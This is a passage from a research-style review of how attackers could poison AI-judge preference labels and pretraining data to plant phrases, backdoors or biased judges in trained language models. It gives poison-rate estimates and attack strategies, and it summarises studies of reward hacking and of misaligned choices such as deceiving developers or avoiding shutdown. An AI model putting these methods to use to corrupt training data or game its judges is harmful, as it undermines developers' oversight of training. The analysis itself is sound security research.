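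Neither result applies directly to text that an AI judge reads. Duan and colleagues used human raters and say they did not test AI judges. Jian and Yang took their labels from what the pictures showed, so no judge was involved. Both attacks also required access to the weights of a network that the developer would use, and text has no direct equivalent of an invisible pixel change.

One of Duan and colleagues' comparisons is closer to planted text. They showed raters good pictures that visibly contained the attacker's concept, such as strawberries, next to poor ones without it. The pictures with the visible concept won 70.83% of the pairs, less often than pictures with a hidden marker did, and the raters flagged none as suspicious.

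### Aiming at an unknown judge

Some persuasive writing carries over from one judge to another. Alazraki and colleagues trained a small model to write instructions that led another model to produce answers Command R+ would score highly. This raised the smaller Cohere model's average score from 7.29 to 7.93, a much larger gain than the invented book reference produced. The method also worked on judges not used in training, and human evaluators rarely flagged the answers. Some of the gain may reflect better answers, since a score doesn't separate quality from flattery. Li and colleagues found that strings discovered on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also fooled a 70-billion-parameter reward model of the same family. An attacker could therefore practice on an open judge and hope that the same text would work on the developer's judge.

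As with planted prompts, however, each pair that the planted answer loses works against the attacker, so occasional successes are not enough for deceived-label poisoning. Suppose an attacker plants 100 false answers with fake citations, each paired with a correct answer. At the error rates Yin and colleagues measured, Claude Opus 4.6 would choose about 21 of the false answers, and the other 79 pairs would train the policy away from both the false claim and the citation. Even Gemma 4 would choose only 49. The citations would weaken the training against the false claim without reversing it, and a warning in the judge's prompt would reduce their effect further.

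Extra length could push a weak judge past the halfway mark, but developers can measure length and limit it, as the Olmo 3 team did. Master keys are a greater danger when a live judge scores each answer alone instead of comparing it with another.

Honest-label poisoning appears to be the better option for an attacker. On Zhou and colleagues' original pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2 agreed with people about which answer was better 80% to 84% of the time. An attacker doesn't need to know which judge a developer uses, because a clearly better answer will usually win with any of them. If 100 good answers carried a marker and won as often as Duan and colleagues' openly marked pictures, 71 pairs would favor the marker and 29 would count against it.

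The marker must not make the answer lose too many of those wins. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that judges penalize an out-of-place reference heavily but a little padding hardly at all, so a mild turn of phrase is safer than one that looks like an attempt to impress. As with a model in a response pool, the answers also have to be better than their rivals, which is harder.

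## Does the bias pass into the trained model?

Winning a comparison helps an attacker only if training on the result changes what the policy does. Suppose an attacker wins preference pairs with answers saying that hard-boiled eggs keep for a month, "as any good cook knows". A policy trained on those pairs might start using the phrase in answers about other things. It might tell people that eggs keep for a month, with or without the phrase. Or it might start confidently stating doubtful claims on any subject. Each outcome needs its own evidence, because a policy can pick up a phrase without changing what it says about eggs.

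### A calculation with 600 pairs

Suppose a dataset has 60,000 preference pairs. In 600 of them, exactly one answer contains the cook's phrase, and the judge picks that answer 480 times. In the other 59,400 pairs, either both answers contain the phrase or neither does.

Reward models usually learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, describe as the most common approach. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

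P(y₊ beats y₋) = σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is the same function as in DPO's formula. Now suppose that the score is the answer's quality plus a fixed bonus w whenever the phrase is present. In the 59,400 pairs the bonus cancels, so they give no information about w. In the 600, if the two answers are otherwise equally good, the marked one wins with probability σ(w). The best fit makes this probability equal to 480/600, which gives

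w = ln(480/120) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The next step is the policy. Reinforcement learning from a reward model tries to maximize the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference copy. The policy that does this best has a known form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Two answers that differ only in the phrase differ in reward by w, so training multiplies the odds of the answer with the phrase by exp(w/β). That factor is 4 at β = 1 and about a million at β = 0.1. If the reference copy used the phrase in 1 of 10,000 answers, the best policy would use it in 4 of 10,000 at β = 1 and in about 99% of answers at β = 0.1.

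DPO has the same optimum, although it never trains a reward model. It treats β times the logarithm of π/π_ref as the reward and fits that to the judge's verdicts. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used β = 0.1 for most of their training runs in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* and found that lower values of β made models easier to poison.

The result depends heavily on how often the marked answer wins.

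| Wins for the marked answer, out of 600 | Fitted bonus w | Odds of the phrase at β = 1 | Odds of the phrase at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | −1.39 | Divided by 4 | Divided by about 1 million |
| 300 | 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 360 | 0.41 | Multiplied by 1.5 | Multiplied by 58 |
| 420 | 0.85 | Multiplied by 2.3 | Multiplied by 4,800 |
| 480 | 1.39 | Multiplied by 4 | Multiplied by about 1 million |

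A low β magnifies small advantages and small disadvantages equally. The false answers with fake citations that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about a fifth of the time would belong in the top row. An attacker who controls the labels can make the marked answer win all 600 pairs, in which case the fitted bonus would have no upper limit.

Adding clean pairs does not change w, because the phrase is absent from them. This fits the finding of Souly and colleagues, and of Hillel and colleagues, that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. But the calculation cannot show how many pairs an attacker needs. With 60 marked pairs and 48 wins, the best estimate of w is still 1.39, but the margin of error is wider (roughly 0.75 to 2.0, against 1.2 to 1.6 for 600 pairs). A rare phrase must also appear often enough in training for a real network to learn anything from it.

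The assumption that the answers are otherwise equally good fits deceived-label poisoning better than honest-label poisoning. If the marked answers won 480 times because they were better, a reward model that measured quality perfectly would learn to predict the wins from quality alone, with w at zero. Honest-label poisoning therefore works only to the extent that the phrase is easier to learn than quality. The strawberry and traffic-light experiments show that this can happen with images, but an outsider writing text has no comparable way to make a phrase easy to learn.

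### Why real training stops short

The factor of a million is a limit that real training does not reach. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) illustrates the gap with a Pythia model and a Qwen model, each trained with one pass of DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs favored the attacker's chosen behavior. After training, Pythia gave the planted answer a higher probability than its rival in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. On new prompts, however, the models produced the attacker's behavior only part of the time.

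The paper suggests this is because DPO rewards a relative preference instead of directly making the chosen answer likely. A model can satisfy DPO by making the rejected answer less probable, or by raising the planted answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, a thousandfold increase that no user would notice. It should be easier to get a model to use a short phrase it already produces occasionally than to give a whole planted answer.

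Longer training narrows the gap. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a Llama 2 model trained with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned at 2.09 out of 5 after two passes over the data and 3.42 after five. Jian and Yang trained their picture-reading model for up to five passes with 8% of the pairs poisoned, and the planted errors persisted while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed high. More passes over the same data evidently do not remove a planted preference, though neither experiment tested more passes over clean data.

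### When the content comes too

Hillel and colleagues' voter, described earlier, needed thousands of poisoned examples to get a model to describe the invented wag as a real animal in open answers. The researchers also tried writing the false answers themselves and adding them to the training set, marked as upvoted, as 10% of its 2,000 examples. The trained model then picked the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. Its score on a short general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

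Control over the wording therefore makes a great difference. An outsider who supplies answers through a response pool or a public dataset has that control, while one who only types prompts into a chatbot does not. But the outsider who supplies answers cannot upvote them, so the 93% applies only to content that a judge approves.

A favorable mention of a brand is more likely to get past an AI judge than a claim that wags exist. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) simulated an attacker who wants a model to mention a particular name, such as Tesla or Starbucks. In 3% of the pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, they had GPT-4o-mini work the name into the chosen answer and added a short trigger sentence to the end of the prompt, without changing the labels. A reward model not used in the attack gave the Tesla versions an average score of 59.5, compared with 60.6 for the original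 chosen answers and 55.3 for the rejected ones. An AI judge would probably have chosen many of the altered answers too. The altered answers were also about a third longer, which may have helped their scores.

After DPO, the models mentioned the name more often when the trigger was present, but the size of the increase varied widely. Averaged over four names, it ranged from less than 1 percentage point to 82 points across 21 models. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the increase was 96 points for Trump but only 4 for Tesla. The attack worked better on larger models in some families and worse in others. An outsider who doesn't know which model the developer will train could not predict the result.

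Without the trigger sentence, most models mentioned the names about as often as models trained on clean data, though paraphrases of the trigger still had some effect. This supports the earlier worry that a policy trained on planted prompts may learn to use Celsius only when somebody asks for it. In another test, Fu and colleagues poisoned pairs whose prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, and left pairs dated 2022 and 2023 clean. The trained models also gave poor answers for 2026 and 2027, although no training prompt had mentioned those years. A planted habit can therefore spread to similar prompts, but these experiments do not show one spreading to every prompt.

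An attack that changes the content of a model's answers may also lower their quality. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on clean data beat the dataset's chosen answers on helpfulness 58% of the time. With a planted name and the trigger, the rate fell to between 26% and 51%, depending on the name. Phi-2, a small model that barely picked up the names, showed no drop.

### How much poison is enough when the attacker sets the labels

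Most experiments on poisoned preference data let the attacker set the labels, usually by swapping the chosen and rejected answers. Their poison rates are a useful upper bound on what planted text could achieve, since an outsider who plants text can only try to influence the judge that assigns the labels.

| Experiment | What the attacker changed | Share poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Swapped labels in selected pairs | 0.3% | Nearly 100% success in changing how a reward model rated the target, in a safety dataset |
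| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Added a trigger and swapped labels in selected pairs | 0.5% | Harmfulness rating of 3.4 out of 5, against 2.3 when they picked the pairs at random |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Added a trigger and swapped labels in random pairs | 1.5% | Compliance with 92.8% of harmful requests containing the trigger |
| Fu and colleagues | Added a trigger and a name, kept the labels | 3% | Name appeared more often by under 1 to 82 points |
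| Fu and colleagues | Added a trigger and swapped labels in UltraFeedback | 5% | Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points and honesty scores by 0.2 to 12 when the trigger appeared |

The two lowest rates depend on knowledge that an outsider would not have. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a copy of the policy on clean data, then poisoned the pairs that this copy found most clear-cut. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs this way had about the same effect as poisoning 4% at random. Earlier attacks on PPO had also needed about 4%, and choosing the pairs carefully had not helped them. The best pairs also varied by model. The top 0.5% for Mistral and for Gemma overlapped by 22%, while Llama 2's had almost nothing in common with either. An outsider who can't copy the developer's policy would probably need a rate closer to the one for random pairs.

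The pairs these attacks poison also all push in the same direction, whereas an outsider's losing pairs would cancel some of the winning ones. To match an attack that poisons 1.5% of a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, or 3,900 pairs, the outsider would need to plant about 6,500 pairs if 80% of them won and 19,500 if 60% did. These figures are rough because losing pairs may not cancel winning ones exactly.

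Poisoning is much harder without a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues also swapped labels without adding a trigger, to make the model more harmful on every prompt. Even with carefully selected pairs, this worked less well than a backdoor with random pairs, and they had to poison a quarter of the data with selected pairs to match the effect of poisoning half of it at random. A planted phrase meant to appear everywhere may be easier to teach than general harmfulness, but no comparable measurement exists for one.

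Fu and colleagues found that the training method mattered less than the share of poisoned data. They compared DPO with four related methods on the same label-swapping attack. The targeted quality dropped by an average of 30.0 points under DPO and 22.7 under IPO, the most resistant of the five. The other three fell between 27 and 29. The frequency of a planted name rose roughly exponentially as the poisoned share increased from 0.01% to 5%. Because the dataset stayed the same size, this does not settle whether the share or the number of poisoned examples was responsible.

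### Lower standards everywhere

The clearest evidence that a judge's bias can lower a policy's general standards comes from Ding and colleagues, whose attacker edits the judge's rubric. They started with a rubric written by people and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it many times. Each round, they showed it some of the judge's correct verdicts on the targeted material, mislabeled as mistakes, so its attempts to improve the rubric pushed the judge toward wrong verdicts. They kept only versions with which the judge, Qwen3-14B, scored at least as well as before on a separate benchmark. In blind comparisons, people tended to prefer the final rubrics to the originals.

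The judge then labeled preference pairs under each rubric, and the researchers trained policies on both sets of labels with DPO. On the targeted material, DeepSeek-V3 preferred the policy trained under the altered rubric in 40.2% of comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness, where 50% would mean no difference. Separate reward models gave similar figures. The policy trained under the altered rubric was often no better than the model before preference training, so in those cases the bad labels had removed the benefit of training.

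The trained policy also did worse on prompts the attacker had not targeted. On the harmlessness benchmark, where the altered rubric had passed its check, the altered policy won only 33.7% of comparisons after training on benchmark prompts, and 23.9% after training on both benchmark and targeted prompts. One altered rubric favored short answers, and the policy trained on its labels answered some questions with a single token. Another scored avoiding a subject as safest, and the policy trained on its labels refused harmless requests.

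The remedies were weak. Besides the majority vote described earlier, the researchers gave the judge a few examples with correct verdicts. This reduced the loss of accuracy from 9.5 points to 9.0 in their main helpfulness setting but increased it from 4.6 to 5.1 in another. Checking the rubric against a second benchmark reduced the 9.5-point loss to 4.3 but left the worst-case loss unchanged at 27.9 points.

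This experiment shows that a judge's bias can pass through labels into a policy, but it does not show an outsider causing the bias. A judge that loses 9.5 points of accuracy on 60,000 pairs gets 5,700 more of them wrong, and the errors all push in a similar direction. By contrast, the phrase in the calculation above appeared in 600 pairs and changed the verdict in at most a few hundred. An outsider has the most influence over the rubric in pipelines like *RubricArmor*'s, which draft one from each user's query, but even there a planted query would affect the rubric for only one prompt.

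### When the judge scores the policy as it learns

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. Duan and colleagues point out that it therefore has no feedback loop in which scoring the policy's new answers amplifies a bias. Under GRPO, a live judge scores new answers during training, which creates this loop.

Lyu and colleagues worked out how often the loop has to turn before it takes hold. Multiplying propensity and false-positive rate by the 256 answers in each step gives exposure as an expected number of rewarded uses. One judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer to 63% of mathematics problems. If the policy produces that brace 4% of the time, the exposure is

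256 × 0.04 × 0.63 ≈ 6.5 rewarded uses per step

In the main experiments, a pattern took hold after the judge had rewarded it a few hundred times. At 6.5 rewards per step, that would happen within about 50 steps. The original policy used the known tricks so rarely that even a judge that accepted all of them would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, so 300 rewards would take over 10,000 steps.

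They tested this account in 36 GRPO runs with seven judges. They added the tricks to the fine-tuning data in varying amounts, so that the tricks the judge favored were not always the ones the policy used often. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone would have predicted that trick in only 6. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 was the first to take hold.

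Six further runs came closer to what an outsider might do. The researchers planted only two tricks, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The policy adopted the one with the higher exposure first in every run. The policy's propensity after fine-tuning was between about 0.4 and 1.3 times the share of examples containing the trick. If propensity equaled that share, reaching the 1.92 threshold against the judge with the 63% error rate would take a share of about 1.2%. That would be about 27,000 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. One uploader could supply that many only through a popular dataset like OpenThoughts3.

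Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. GRPO compares answers within a group, and the judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems but nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted trick therefore stood out much more on a hard problem, and training reinforced it about 2.6 times as strongly. Blocking one trick by rule did not prevent exploitation in any of four runs, and blocking the trick that had won out delayed the first exploit by only 10 and 20 steps. These results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on mathematics problems, and the tricks were whole answers with no solution in them, like the master keys. A phrase added to an ordinary answer would probably gain a smaller advantage.

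That case is closer to an experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They biased a judge by a known amount, adding half a point to its normal 0-to-1 score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two kinds of task, following instructions and giving health advice, which made eight combinations of feature and task.

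The policy took up the feature in six of them, starting between step 68 and step 478. It did not learn to add blessings when following instructions or to use the special format when giving health advice. Wang and colleagues think those features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover in time. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' account of propensity. Once a policy had discovered a feature, use of that feature usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps.

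The policies trained with a biased judge also did worse at their tasks. On a test of instruction following, they scored 23.7 to 27.3, while the policy trained with an unbiased judge scored 33.3. On health questions, they scored 36.1 to 44.4, compared with 47.4 for the policy trained with an unbiased judge. A developer might miss this because, on a general benchmark that used another AI judge, the policy that had learned to praise itself while following instructions scored 10.5, and the one trained with an unbiased judge scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge favored the same habits.

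They found that the policy discovered a feature sooner when answers containing it tended to be good, which bears on honest-label poisoning. Particular words were about as common in good answers to instructions as in bad ones, and took hold at step 116. Self-praise was rarer in good answers and took hold at step 478. An outsider who had already taught a policy to use a phrase mainly in its better answers might therefore make the phrase spread faster under a live judge. If the judge gave no extra credit for the phrase, however, it would spread only because it appeared in good answers, and training would stop favoring it once it was as common in bad ones.

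### What later training removes

Developers rarely stop after one stage of training, so a planted habit also has to survive the later stages. Sanderson and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. They used 24,500 fine-tuning examples, including 4,500 that taught the model to refuse. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough to make the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean DPO or PPO then reduced that rate to almost zero in all four models.

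The backdoor had become inactive but was still present. A small amount of poisoned preference data, in which the attacker had swapped the labels, reactivated it. The table gives results for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, after DPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Compliance with triggered harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
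| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

The researchers compare these as ways of splitting one budget, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. In the last row, 0.5% of the refusals is about 22 examples, which had the effect of several hundred poisoned pairs. Someone checking either dataset alone would conclude that the attack had failed or barely worked.

With PPO, swapping labels in 5% of the reward model's pairs and poisoning the refusals each had almost no effect alone. Together they succeeded in the larger models but not in the smallest. A clean DPO stage between fine-tuning and PPO blocked the combined attack, but a backdoor planted in the DPO data lasted through PPO. A backdoor therefore seems more likely to survive if it is planted later in training.

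An outsider could try the fine-tuning half of this attack through a public dataset. For the preference half, they would have to get past the judge, which would seldom choose an answer that complies with a harmful request over one that refuses. It should be easier to get a stock phrase past the judge. Nobody has tried planting a phrase in fine-tuning data and combining it with preference pairs in which an honest AI judge happens to favor that phrase.

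Sanderson and colleagues did not test GRPO, reasoning that its rewards come from rules and its training uses no outside labels. This reasoning does not apply to the general chat prompts in Olmo 3's last training stage, where an AI judge gives the score.

### The experiment nobody has run

A fair test of the whole chain, from planted text through an unaltered AI judge to the trained policy, could use an open pipeline such as Olmo 3's. One team would write answers containing a marker, some of them good and some misleading, without seeing the judge's instructions. Another team would add these to the response pool and run the pipeline as usual. Training four policies would show how the bias travels:

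| Answers in the training pairs | Answers the judge read when labeling | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Without the marker | Without the marker | Baseline |
| With the marker | With the marker | The whole attack |
| With the marker | Without the marker | Whether the phrase spreads on honest labels alone |
| Without the marker | With the marker | Whether wrong labels do damage once the phrase is gone |

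The third policy matters most to an attacker who prefers honest labels, and the fourth matters most to a developer who plans to delete suspicious phrases after the judge has finished. Each policy would need several training runs, because chance differences between runs could easily be as large as the effect.

Each outcome would need its own measurement. To test for the phrase, researchers could ask the four policies ordinary questions and count how often it appears in the answers. If the baseline used it once in 10,000 answers and the attack raised that to four, 100,000 answers per policy would give about 10 uses without the attack and 40 with it. Measuring the probability that each policy assigns to the phrase would take less computation. To test for content, they would ask about eggs in prompts unlike any of the planted ones.

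Drift in general standards is the hardest to measure, because the judge that caused it can't be trusted to notice it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a suitable method, developed for a related problem. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger model from a different family both grade the policy's answers to prompts unlike those in training. The share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger model rejects shows how far the policy has learned to satisfy the training judge in particular. The stronger model can be wrong too, so people would need to check a sample.

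The researchers would then have to continue training with clean data and a live judge, and measure again after each stage. A first version could be small. Lyu and colleagues' study, with 46 reinforcement learning runs, took about 242 hours on single graphics processors, and Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned 7-billion-parameter models on machines with four ordinary research graphics cards.

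## Poisoning what the judge itself learned

A judge is a language model trained on web pages and public datasets before developers use it to compare answers. An attacker could therefore plant text in that data to try to make future judges prefer answers containing a marker, instead of trying to manipulate a trained judge one answer at a time.

### Two places to put the text

An attacker can plant the phrase "as any good cook knows" in answers that a judge will compare, or publish text that trains future judges to give high marks to answers containing the phrase.

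| | Planted in an answer the judge scores | Planted in text the judge learned from |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | During labeling, as the judge reads it | After the judge's own training, perhaps a year or more later |
| How long it lasts | Until the labeling ends, though the labels remain | As long as anyone uses that judge |
| How many labels it can change | Those of the few pairs that contain the answer | Potentially every pair in which only one answer has the marker |
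| What the attacker must foresee | Which answers the developer will collect, and how good their rivals will be | Which models will become judges, what later training will erase, and whether the marker will turn up in answers |

One planted answer can appear in three pairs under UltraFeedback's design, which pairs each of four answers with the other three, but in only one pair under Olmo 3's. A biased judge would favor the marker in every pipeline that used that judge, but only when an answer contained the marker. In the earlier calculation, only 600 of 60,000 pairs had the phrase in exactly one answer, so even a judge that always preferred the phrase could change at most 600 labels. An attacker with a rare marker therefore has to both bias the judge and get marked answers into the pairs.

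An attacker who chose something that ordinary answers already contain, such as a well-known brand name, would not need the second planting. But the judge will also have read a great deal of honest text about the brand, and the planted text would have to outweigh it.

Cleaning up the data is harder when the judge itself is poisoned. Developers who find planted answers can delete them and keep the other labels. But if they suspect the judge and don't know the marker, they can't tell which labels are wrong and may have to relabel everything with a different judge.

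### What researchers have planted in pretraining

Early poisoning experiments on large language models altered the data for fine-tuning or preference training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned the pretraining data instead and tested what effects remained after clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned.

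They tested four attacks separately. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat the private instructions in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model prefer one thing to another. All except the attack for harmful requests survived the later training. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

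The attack on preferences comes closest to biasing a judge. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, aiming, for example, to make the model favor HP printers over Epson ones or state that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. They wrote 50 questions for each pair, used 40 in the poisoned documents and kept 10 for testing. They compared the model's probabilities for an answer favoring the attacker's choice and one favoring the alternative. Poisoned models leaned toward the attacker's choice more often than clean models did, for both products and facts.

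A model with that bias might also give higher marks to an answer recommending HP, but Zhang and colleagues measured only what the models were likely to write and did not ask them to grade other models' answers. Their result also fits poorly with Graf and colleagues' later finding that clean fine-tuning removed most of a planted brand preference. Zhang and colleagues planned to release all 105 model checkpoints, which would let anyone ask the poisoned ones to grade answers about printers, although models this small may be poor judges of anything.

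Souly and colleagues used the gibberish attack in their 250-document experiments. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens. A hundred documents were too few for the attack to work. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

They also continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. This is probably their most relevant result for judges, because some judges are general models that developers fine-tuned on a public set of graded answers.

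Hu and colleagues, whose poisoned agents ran an attacker's command, compared two kinds of poisoned document. One showed the behavior in an imitation chat transcript, and the other stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. The 92.7% success rate mentioned earlier for the 4-billion-parameter model came from the prose documents. With transcripts, the rate was 3.2%. When the trigger was a rare string instead of an ordinary file path, the rates were 10.5% for prose and zero for transcripts.

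The researchers suggest that a transcript teaches the model a pattern of response, which later chat training overwrites, while a statement teaches it a belief that the later training never corrects. The backdoor's success rate was low after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the chat format, and jumped to 92.0% after clean supervised fine-tuning. A developer who tested the model only right after pretraining would probably have missed the backdoor.

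None of these teams tried to bias a judge. Souly and colleagues list as an open question whether more complex behavior takes more poisoned data, and Hu and colleagues are unsure whether anything beyond a memorized string would last equally well. A judge that scores one answer at a time may be easier to corrupt than one that compares two, because it could give the same top score whenever the marker appears. A judge that compares two answers would have to identify which one contains the marker in order to favor it, so a memorized reply would not be enough.

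### A poisoned judge, by level of access

Tong and colleagues targeted judging itself. They built a judge by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 100,000 answers graded from 1 to 5, with a 10% poison rate. They also trained a second model to put the trigger in every answer, much like an attacker's model in a response pool. The judge then scored that model's answers to 80 questions.

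The researchers compared three levels of attacker access. An attacker who poisons web pages can write the answers in the judge's training data but not the scores. They simulated this by adding the trigger only to answers that already had the top score. A malicious annotator can also set the scores. An attacker who distributes a poisoned model controls everything, including which examples to alter. The table shows the judge's average score for the attacker's answers before and after the poisoning.

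| What the attacker controls | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Answers and scores | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Answers, scores and choice of examples | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

With the rare word, the malicious annotator got the top score 25% of the time, compared with 1% for the weakest attacker and 94% for the strongest.

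Only the top row resembles what an outsider could do, and its one gain is uncertain. The "before" scores come from unpoisoned judges yet range from 1.31 to 2.38, so a rise of one point is not far outside the variation between runs. The attacker's answers were also poor (GPT-4o-mini gave them an average of 1.60), and a score of 2.33 would seldom beat a decent competing answer.

Tong and colleagues report a 20% gain from web poisoning in their abstract but do not explain the figure. It probably comes from the rise of 1.01 points, which is 20% of the five-point maximum. The same rise is 77% of the original score of 1.31. Neither percentage measures how often the marked answer would win a comparison, which is what matters for preference pairs.

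The researchers tested that separately, with a judge that chose between the attacker's answers and those of a clean Gemma model. When the attacker controlled only the answers, the rare word raised the attacker's wins from 15 to 25 out of 80. When the attacker also controlled the scores, wins went from 22 to 20. With full control, they rose from 18 to 76. At every level of control, answers marked with triggers based on style or sentence structure won less often than before.

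Even if the gain from 15 to 25 wins is real, the marked answers still lost 55 comparisons, and training on those pairs would push a policy away from the marker. The attacker would do better by marking better answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, going from 15 wins to 25 adds about 0.67 to the score difference. If that bonus also applied between two equally good answers, the marked one would win about 66% of the time. That would be a useful advantage, but the estimate rests on ten extra wins in a small test.

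It makes sense that poisoning the answers alone has a weak effect. If an answer deserves a 5, its quality already explains the score, so the judge has little need to learn the trigger. With full control, the attacker relabeled only answers that had not earned the top score, which left the trigger as the best explanation for the new score. The attack then needed much less data. Even at a poison rate of 1%, the judge gave the attacker's answers the top score 76% or 81% of the time (the paper reports both figures).

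Under full control, the trigger also worked outside the answer. The judge gave the top score 60% of the time when the researchers planted the trigger in the question and 67.5% when they planted it in the rubric. In a preference pair, both answers share the question and the rubric, so a bonus triggered there would mostly cancel out, as would a remark in a planted prompt.

### Averaging two judges

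As a defense, Tong and colleagues recommend model merging, which means averaging the weights of two models that started from the same base model:

θ_merged = 0.5 θ_A + 0.5 θ_B

The test used two poisoned models, one that had learned to score single answers and one that had learned to compare pairs. Averaging them is meant to dilute whatever each learned about the trigger while keeping both judging skills. Merging takes very little compute because it requires no further training.

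Merging worked completely against the strongest attack on single-answer scores, cutting the average score from 4.90 to 1.62 and the share of top scores from 93.8% to zero. In pairwise comparisons, the attacker's answers still won 58.8% of the time after merging, down from 95%. Against the attacker who controlled only the answers, merging barely changed the average score (2.33 before, 2.38 after) and raised the attacker's pairwise win rate from 31.2% to 46.2%.

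Two other defenses did no better against that weak attacker. Further fine-tuning on clean data cut the strongest attack's share of top scores from 93.8% to 6.25%, but the weak attacker's average rose slightly, to 2.46. Showing the judge five worked examples of good grading raised the weak attacker's average to 3.24. The weak attack may have made the judge more lenient in general, or most of its gain may have been chance. Either way, a defense would have little trigger-specific learning to remove. Scoring the same answers without the rare word would help distinguish these explanations.

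Merging would also work poorly against poison in pretraining. If the fault is already in the base model, both judges inherit it, and averaging their weights would probably leave most of it in place. A developer who rents a closed judge cannot merge it with another, because only the company that owns the model has its weights.

### Could public writing about judges change them?

Hu and colleagues' statements worked better than their demonstrations, so an attacker might be able to influence a judge with ordinary articles about how AI judges grade instead of thousands of graded answers. Researchers already publish papers reporting that judges favor long or confident answers, and future judges will probably learn from those papers.

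Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Alignment Pretraining* that writing about AI can change how a model trained on it behaves. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text plus 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data, varying only the content about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

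| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI misbehaving added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Removing existing public writing lowered the misaligned share by 14 points on one set of topics and 18 on the other, so that writing had an effect without any attacker. Adding documents about misbehavior had a small effect that did not spread to other topics. After clean fine-tuning and DPO, the model trained on those documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, although Tice and colleagues report that other ways of adding such documents produced a lasting increase. The effect of documents about good behavior mostly lasted. After the later training,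 the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

If the same pattern holds for grading, a planted convention that sounds like good practice would last longer. Later training might correct a claim that graders take bribes, but it would have no reason to correct a claim that fair graders reward answers naming their sources. This is a guess, because Tice and colleagues did not study judging. They also added far more text than an outsider could plant. Their added documents made up about 1% of the training text, or 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 13,000 times as much as in the 250-document attack.

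But training a model on documents about a behavior does not always change how it behaves. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a scoring system, as compatible with being well aligned. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, where it could earn rewards by cheating. They hoped the documents would keep the cheating from spreading into wider misbehavior, a problem called emergent misalignment, but the documents did not prevent it.

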